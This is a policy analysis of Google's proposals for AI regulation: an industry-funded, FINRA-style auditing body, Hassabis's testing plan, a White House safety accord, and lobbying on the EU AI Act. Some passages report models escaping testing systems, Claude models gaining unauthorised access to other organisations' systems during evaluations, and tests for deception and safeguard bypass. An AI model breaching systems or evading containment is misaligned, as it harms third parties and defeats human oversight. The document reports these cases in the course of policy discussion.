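Google's main precedents are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). FINRA writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join FINRA.

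FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that a former head of enforcement thinks its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" to warn investors. It labeled none in the first year, while a consultancy that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that deserved it. Zero is strikingly low even if the consultancy, whose clients include people who sue brokers, counted generously.

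NERC's history gives less support to a plan that starts with voluntary audits. Its reliability standards for the electricity grid were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards, and in 2005 Congress provided for mandatory ones under federal supervision. NERC's trustees are also independent of the power companies, whereas Google would put industry representatives on the FARO's board.

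Congress gave both bodies their legal force. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, though the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has a similar role over NERC. Any of the three departments Google suggests would presumably need a new law before it could supervise a FARO with binding powers. Another of Google's precedents, the American Medical Association, has no such powers. Doctors do not have to join it, and they get their licences from state medical boards.

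### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, nearly three weeks after the white paper, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He also proposed a body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry, but it would do considerably more than the FARO.

Hassabis wants the body to arrange tests of the models themselves from the start. Developers would share a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to examine it for cyber, biological and other dangers. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Developers would help write the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests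 had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Google's white paper contains nothing similar, and in 2023 Google dismissed calls for a pause as unlikely to work. Hassabis's version avoids one of Google's 2023 objections, the risk of falling behind, at least among companies that belong to the body. Kahn notes that it would not stop a government from developing a model for its own use.

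Hassabis told Axios in an interview that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, according to Kahn, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear, precise plan for making them mandatory.

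Axios describes the essay as a personal manifesto, and it is unclear how much of it Google has adopted as policy. Walker kept to the FARO when he spoke to Lawfare two weeks later. If Google supports mandatory tests and a possible slowdown, it could add them to its formal proposal.

### What Washington has done

The administration has made more progress on early access than on a new regulator. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Aruba Today, *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*). The agreements renegotiated deals from the Biden years. The June executive order then called for a general framework for early access. An official has since described the framework as final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the government still had not published it in mid-October.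 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

In July the administration was also considering an independent body to vet AI models, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kahn writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and that the SEC would have overseen the body. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but that it stalled. Congress has not created a FARO either.

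Instead, on 29 September, Pichai and the leaders of five other companies signed a White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Developers monitor their models during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
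4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that managers fix the problems.

Pichai compared the accord to the financial controls that large companies use, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The accord is in some ways stricter than the first stage of Google's FARO plan. It explicitly covers training, and the outside auditor checks whether the controls work as well as whether the company followed its procedures. But it creates no legal duties and has the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Trump called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating". He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

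### Capture and secrecy

The most common objection to a FARO is that the companies it regulates would control it, because they would pay for it, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) adds that Google wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". That instruction would make it harder for the board to delay a product because the evidence is incomplete, as a regulator sometimes must.

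In a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the system in which companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by requiring public governors to outnumber industry ones, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that board seats alone are enough. They want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, and AI companies to pay for shared testing tools.

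When Frazier asked whether this was another attempt by big technology companies to protect themselves from competition, Walker said such questions were the right ones to ask. He said that the designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, then returned to the need for experts who can keep up with the technology. Google is right that expertise is a problem, as Gondwe accepts, but solving it doesn't require industry seats on the board. Gondwe proposes a public-interest majority, funding required by law and administered independently, and limits on officials moving between the regulator and the companies. The FARO could still hire the same people under these rules. Hassabis already supports an independent majority, so Google could accept at least that proposal fairly easily.

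Gondwe also wants the FARO to publish summaries of audit findings, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. This seems practical, judging by Google's own precedents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies, publishes much of what it finds, though it withholds some criticisms if a firm corrects the problem within a year.

Nguyen and colleagues are closer to Google's position on procedural audits. They argue that the science of testing frontier models is too immature for anyone to certify a particular model as safe, so a new body should start by certifying processes. But they also want continuous monitoring, which a yearly audit does not provide.

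### Everyday harms and the "kill switch"

Gondwe objects more broadly to the two tracks, in which Google reserves a new institution for cyberattacks and weapons and treats other harms as familiar enough for existing law. That law usually requires a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible. But a chatbot that summarises a local newspaper's reporting may slowly take away its readers and advertising without copying any one article. Software that ranks applicants, assigns shifts and recommends dismissals may change who has power in a workplace, although each decision looks minor.

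Walker told Frazier that jobs, children's safety and energy need different answers, and that existing laws are a good foundation but need updating. He is probably right that a body of weapons and cybersecurity specialists should not also be responsible for protecting newspapers. Google also wants some new rules for everyday AI. In its paper, it asks for federal requirements on watermarks and on chatbots that children use, in firmer language than it uses for frontier audits. Gondwe's criticism is stronger on employment, where Google supports "meaningful human oversight" of critical decisions but proposes no specific duty for employers.

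Models had recently broken out of their testing systems, and some people in Washington were discussing a "kill switch", a means of shutting down a dangerous model. Frazier also asked Walker why Google would not go that far. Walker replied that the FARO would complement testing by national laboratories and classified agencies, and that a lighter approach would keep American models competitive. When Frazier returned to the subject, Walker said the goal was to build safe models and avoid reaching a "break glass" moment.

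Prevention is a sensible goal, but it does not settle who should be able to shut down a model when prevention fails. Anthropic has reported four recent cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations, according to Mascellino. A FARO that relied on an attestation before release could therefore receive it after that kind of harm had happened. Nguyen and colleagues propose giving evaluators access to models that companies use only internally, which would let outsiders look for the danger earlier.

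## What has Google said about the EU AI Act, and what has it signed?

Google has criticised the EU AI Act since legislators were drafting it, but it has signed both of the voluntary codes that help companies comply. It signed the first in full, including the optional copyright chapter.

### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act became law in 2024. It places duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as Google's Gemini. Article 53 requires developers to document each model, publish a summary of the content they trained it on, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Independent experts wrote the GPAI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.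 The Code turns these duties into 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

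### Lobbying on the Act and the Code

Google's early public comments were friendly. In *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper* (2020), Google applauded the Commission's plans to build up European AI.

The harder argument was over whether the Act should cover general-purpose models at all. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), which draws on documents the campaign group obtained, reports that American technology companies lobbied against the idea when EU legislators began to consider it. DataEthics' summary of that research, *Corporate Europe*, names Google and Microsoft in particular. The lobbying was consistent with Google's public view that deployers should assess the risks.

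Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported in late 2023 that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year. The figure measures companies' access, but not its effect on the Act. In December 2023, negotiators put duties on general-purpose models into the Act but left much of the detail to a code of practice. The companies had lost the argument about whether there would be rules, but the code gave them another chance to influence what the rules meant.

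In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in drafting the Code, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl. The AI Office had admitted nearly 400 organisations, so developers were outnumbered, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Civil society organisations got one workshop, after the third draft, when only minor changes were still possible. In February Walker publicly called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", as GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reported.

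In confidential papers to EU governments, Google asked that the drafters move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones. Microsoft asked for the same change in identical words, and the drafters made it. The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated or borrowed from the same trade association, though the drafters may have had their own reasons for agreeing.

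Both companies also objected to a duty to check the copyright status of datasets acquired from others, which they argued would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain information, and the drafters removed the measure from the final Code, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The final Code was less favorable to the companies on websites that routinely infringe copyright. Developers must exclude them, whereas earlier drafts required only reasonable efforts to avoid them, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

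### "Restrictive foreign AI barriers"

While it lobbied in Brussels, Google also urged the US administration to combat "restrictive foreign AI barriers", in the same March 2025 filing where it called for preemption of state laws. It complained that some governments wanted to impose "undue bureaucratic burdens", often ones that would mainly affect American companies, and argued that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. It wanted the State and Commerce Departments to help deter such measures. Google named the EU when it objected to broad disclosure rules, which it said harmed security and innovation "while providing little public benefit".

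As an alternative, Google proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government to assess a model for national security dangers and other countries would accept the result. Google later sought the same arrangement for the FARO's checks. Home government testing would spare companies duplicated work, but European regulators would have to rely on American tests of Gemini, and the tests Google described in the filing were voluntary.

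At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to criticise the Code and press for a pause in implementing the Act. Google's request may have contributed, but the administration probably needed little persuading, since Vice President JD Vance had already attacked European AI regulation in February.

### Three complaints and a signature

On 30 July 2025, three days before the rules on general-purpose models took effect, Walker announced in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that Google would join. Google did not opt out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Walker also warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. He didn't say which provisions he meant, but each complaint matches a different chapter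 of the Code.

The copyright complaint concerns Article 53(1)(c) of the Act and the Code's Copyright chapter. EU law already lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner opts out in a suitable form. Under the Code, a signatory's crawlers (programs that collect web pages) must obey robots.txt, a file listing what a site's owner doesn't allow crawlers to visit. Signatories must also respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, leave technical protections intact, and exclude sites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* describes another measure, which requires safeguards against outputs that reproduce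 protected training material.

Much of this restates existing law, and some people in the arts think it asks too little. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* objects that the rule on piracy sites covers only infringement on a commercial scale. A German court had interpreted opt-outs broadly, to include statements in ordinary language, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025). One court does not settle EU law, but on that reading existing law was stricter than a rule limited to robots.txt. The measure on outputs is perhaps the most likely to count as a "departure" from existing law, although Google says it filters outputs anyway.

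The complaint about approvals probably refers to the Safety and Security chapter, which covers Article 55. Signatories assess a model's systemic risks before release, in many cases with outside evaluators, and report to the Commission's AI Office. They do not need the office's approval, so any delay would come mainly from the assessment and reporting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the third draft's provisions on outside assessment and early information sharing because they could help find dangers before deployment. It also noted that the draft largely drew on companies' existing safety practices and voluntary commitments. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework already provides for many such tests, so a long delay seems unlikely, though good outside evaluators may be scarce.

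Trade secrets come up mainly in the Transparency chapter, which includes a form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Developers give this information to regulators who request it and, in part, to companies that build on the model. They don't have to publish the form, and the Act requires officials to protect confidential information. Authors, by contrast, complain that developers disclose too little. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without a list of the works used in training, "we can neither file complaints nor check if opt-outs are respected."

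### The €1.4 trillion

In the same post, Walker wrote that AI could boost Europe's economy "by 8% (€1.4 trillion) annually by 2034". The figure comes from Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024), a study that Google commissioned. The consultants estimated that in about ten years, when the effect peaks, GDP would be 8% higher than without generative AI. Walker's "annually" could suggest growth of 8% every year instead. He also used the top of the consultants' range for the gain, which was €1.2 to €1.4 trillion. *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive* (Brittin, 2024) quoted the full range when Google publicised the study.

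The consultants used a Goldman Sachs method, which estimates the share of work tasks that generative AI could do. They assumed that:

- adoption would be widespread within ten years
- AI would make people in 61% of jobs more productive
- total employment would not change, because displaced workers would find other jobs

The gain would fall to 5% if few of those workers found new jobs, and to only 2% if adoption came five years late.

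The late-adoption figure is the best support for Walker's warning, but it assumes a five-year delay. The study came out in September 2024, before the first draft of the Code, so it can't show that the Code would cause a delay. The consultants also caution that the gain may partly overlap with growth economists already forecast. They refer readers to Google's own opportunity agenda, among other sources, for more detail on policy.

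### Meta and xAI

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, called it an "over-reach" and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Engadget's *Google will sign EU's AI Code of Practice*. Stieffatre reported in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and described the copyright provisions as "clearly over-reach". xAI therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

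Google could have done the same. It evidently thought the benefits of signing the copyright chapter outweighed its objections. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an exaggeration, since Meta didn't sign, but companies were under some pressure. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), which defends the Code for clarifying the Act's obligations, concludes that many signed to avoid the risk of non-compliance or damage to their reputations.

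### Training on the public web

Google's copyright complaint is part of a wider position. In its March 2025 filing, it asked the US government to preserve access to public material for training, through exceptions for text and data mining and fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Walker made the case at greater length in Singapore in August 2026 (Walker (2026), *Google at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property*). He said that a student who reads library books, learns how plots work and then writes a novel has not infringed copyright, and that AI training works in an "analytically identical way". He argued that requiring a commercial licence for every piece of public training data would end AI innovation.

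Walker's comparison leaves out the copying. A student reads the library's copy, whereas a developer makes its own copies on an enormous scale for a product that may compete with the authors. The EU has a text-and-data-mining exception because this kind of copying could otherwise need permission. The comparison works better as a defence of learning a style or technique, which copyright doesn't protect.

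Walker wants a broad right to train, with a machine-readable opt-out, and he praised the EU as a pioneer of this approach. That is consistent with his complaint a year earlier if he likes the EU's copyright law but not what the Code adds to it. Besides robots.txt, site owners can use Google-Extended to keep their content out of Google's AI training, and there are separate settings for generative AI features in Search. Walker wants copyright law to focus on outputs. Google uses filters to stop its models from reproducing training material exactly, and it removes infringing material when rights holders report it.

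Gondwe, the critic of Google's two-track plan, objects that opting out favours those with the resources to do it. A newspaper group can pay someone to maintain its robots.txt file and look for crawlers that ignore it. A freelance writer often can't edit the file at all, because the work is on somebody else's website. Opting out now also doesn't affect models already trained on the work. Individual licences would favour large publishers too, since they can afford to negotiate, so better opt-outs may help small creators more than licensing would. In December 2025 the Commission was consulting on opt-out methods, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). A signal attached to the work would help the freelancer if crawlers had to respect it.

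### Simplification and a second code

In February 2026 Walker spoke in Dublin at an event organised by Google and the Institute of International and European Affairs, a think tank. Ireland was due to take over the presidency of the Council of the EU in July. The Currency's *Google’s global affairs boss wants Ireland’s EU presidency to push simplification* reports that Walker said newer EU technology rules "have lots of open questions" and that Ireland should push simplification further. Fakti.bg's *Google comments on Europe's rejection of American technology* reports that he also told the Financial Times that Europe faced a "paradox", because it wanted growth but restricted the technology that could help produce it.

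The EU was already amending the Act through a "digital omnibus", which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028. The law also clarifies that the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Google will therefore presumably deal mainly with the AI Office over the Gemini app, instead of 27 national regulators.

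Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed the omnibus largely to lobbying by big technology companies, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Google wanted simpler rules, but so did the heads of leading European companies, who in July 2025 had asked for a two-year pause. The postponements also don't cover the duties on general-purpose models that Walker had complained about. The AI Office could enforce those duties against new models from August 2026, under the timetable in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

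On 24 July 2026 Google announced that it would sign a second code, on marking AI-generated content. The Act requires developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Google already had SynthID, which embeds an imperceptible watermark in what a model generates. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners in spreading watermarking tools that use SynthID. A marking requirement could make SynthID more valuable, so Google has a commercial reason to prefer this code to the first. However, Google told the White House in 2025 that motivated people can remove watermarks.

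Massin still warned that adding rules while the technology was evolving could undermine Europe's goal of simplification, and that overlapping labels would confuse people. The concern about labels is reasonable for visible notices, which the Act requires for deepfakes, but it doesn't apply to invisible watermarks. A month earlier, Google had asked for federal watermarking requirements in the United States.
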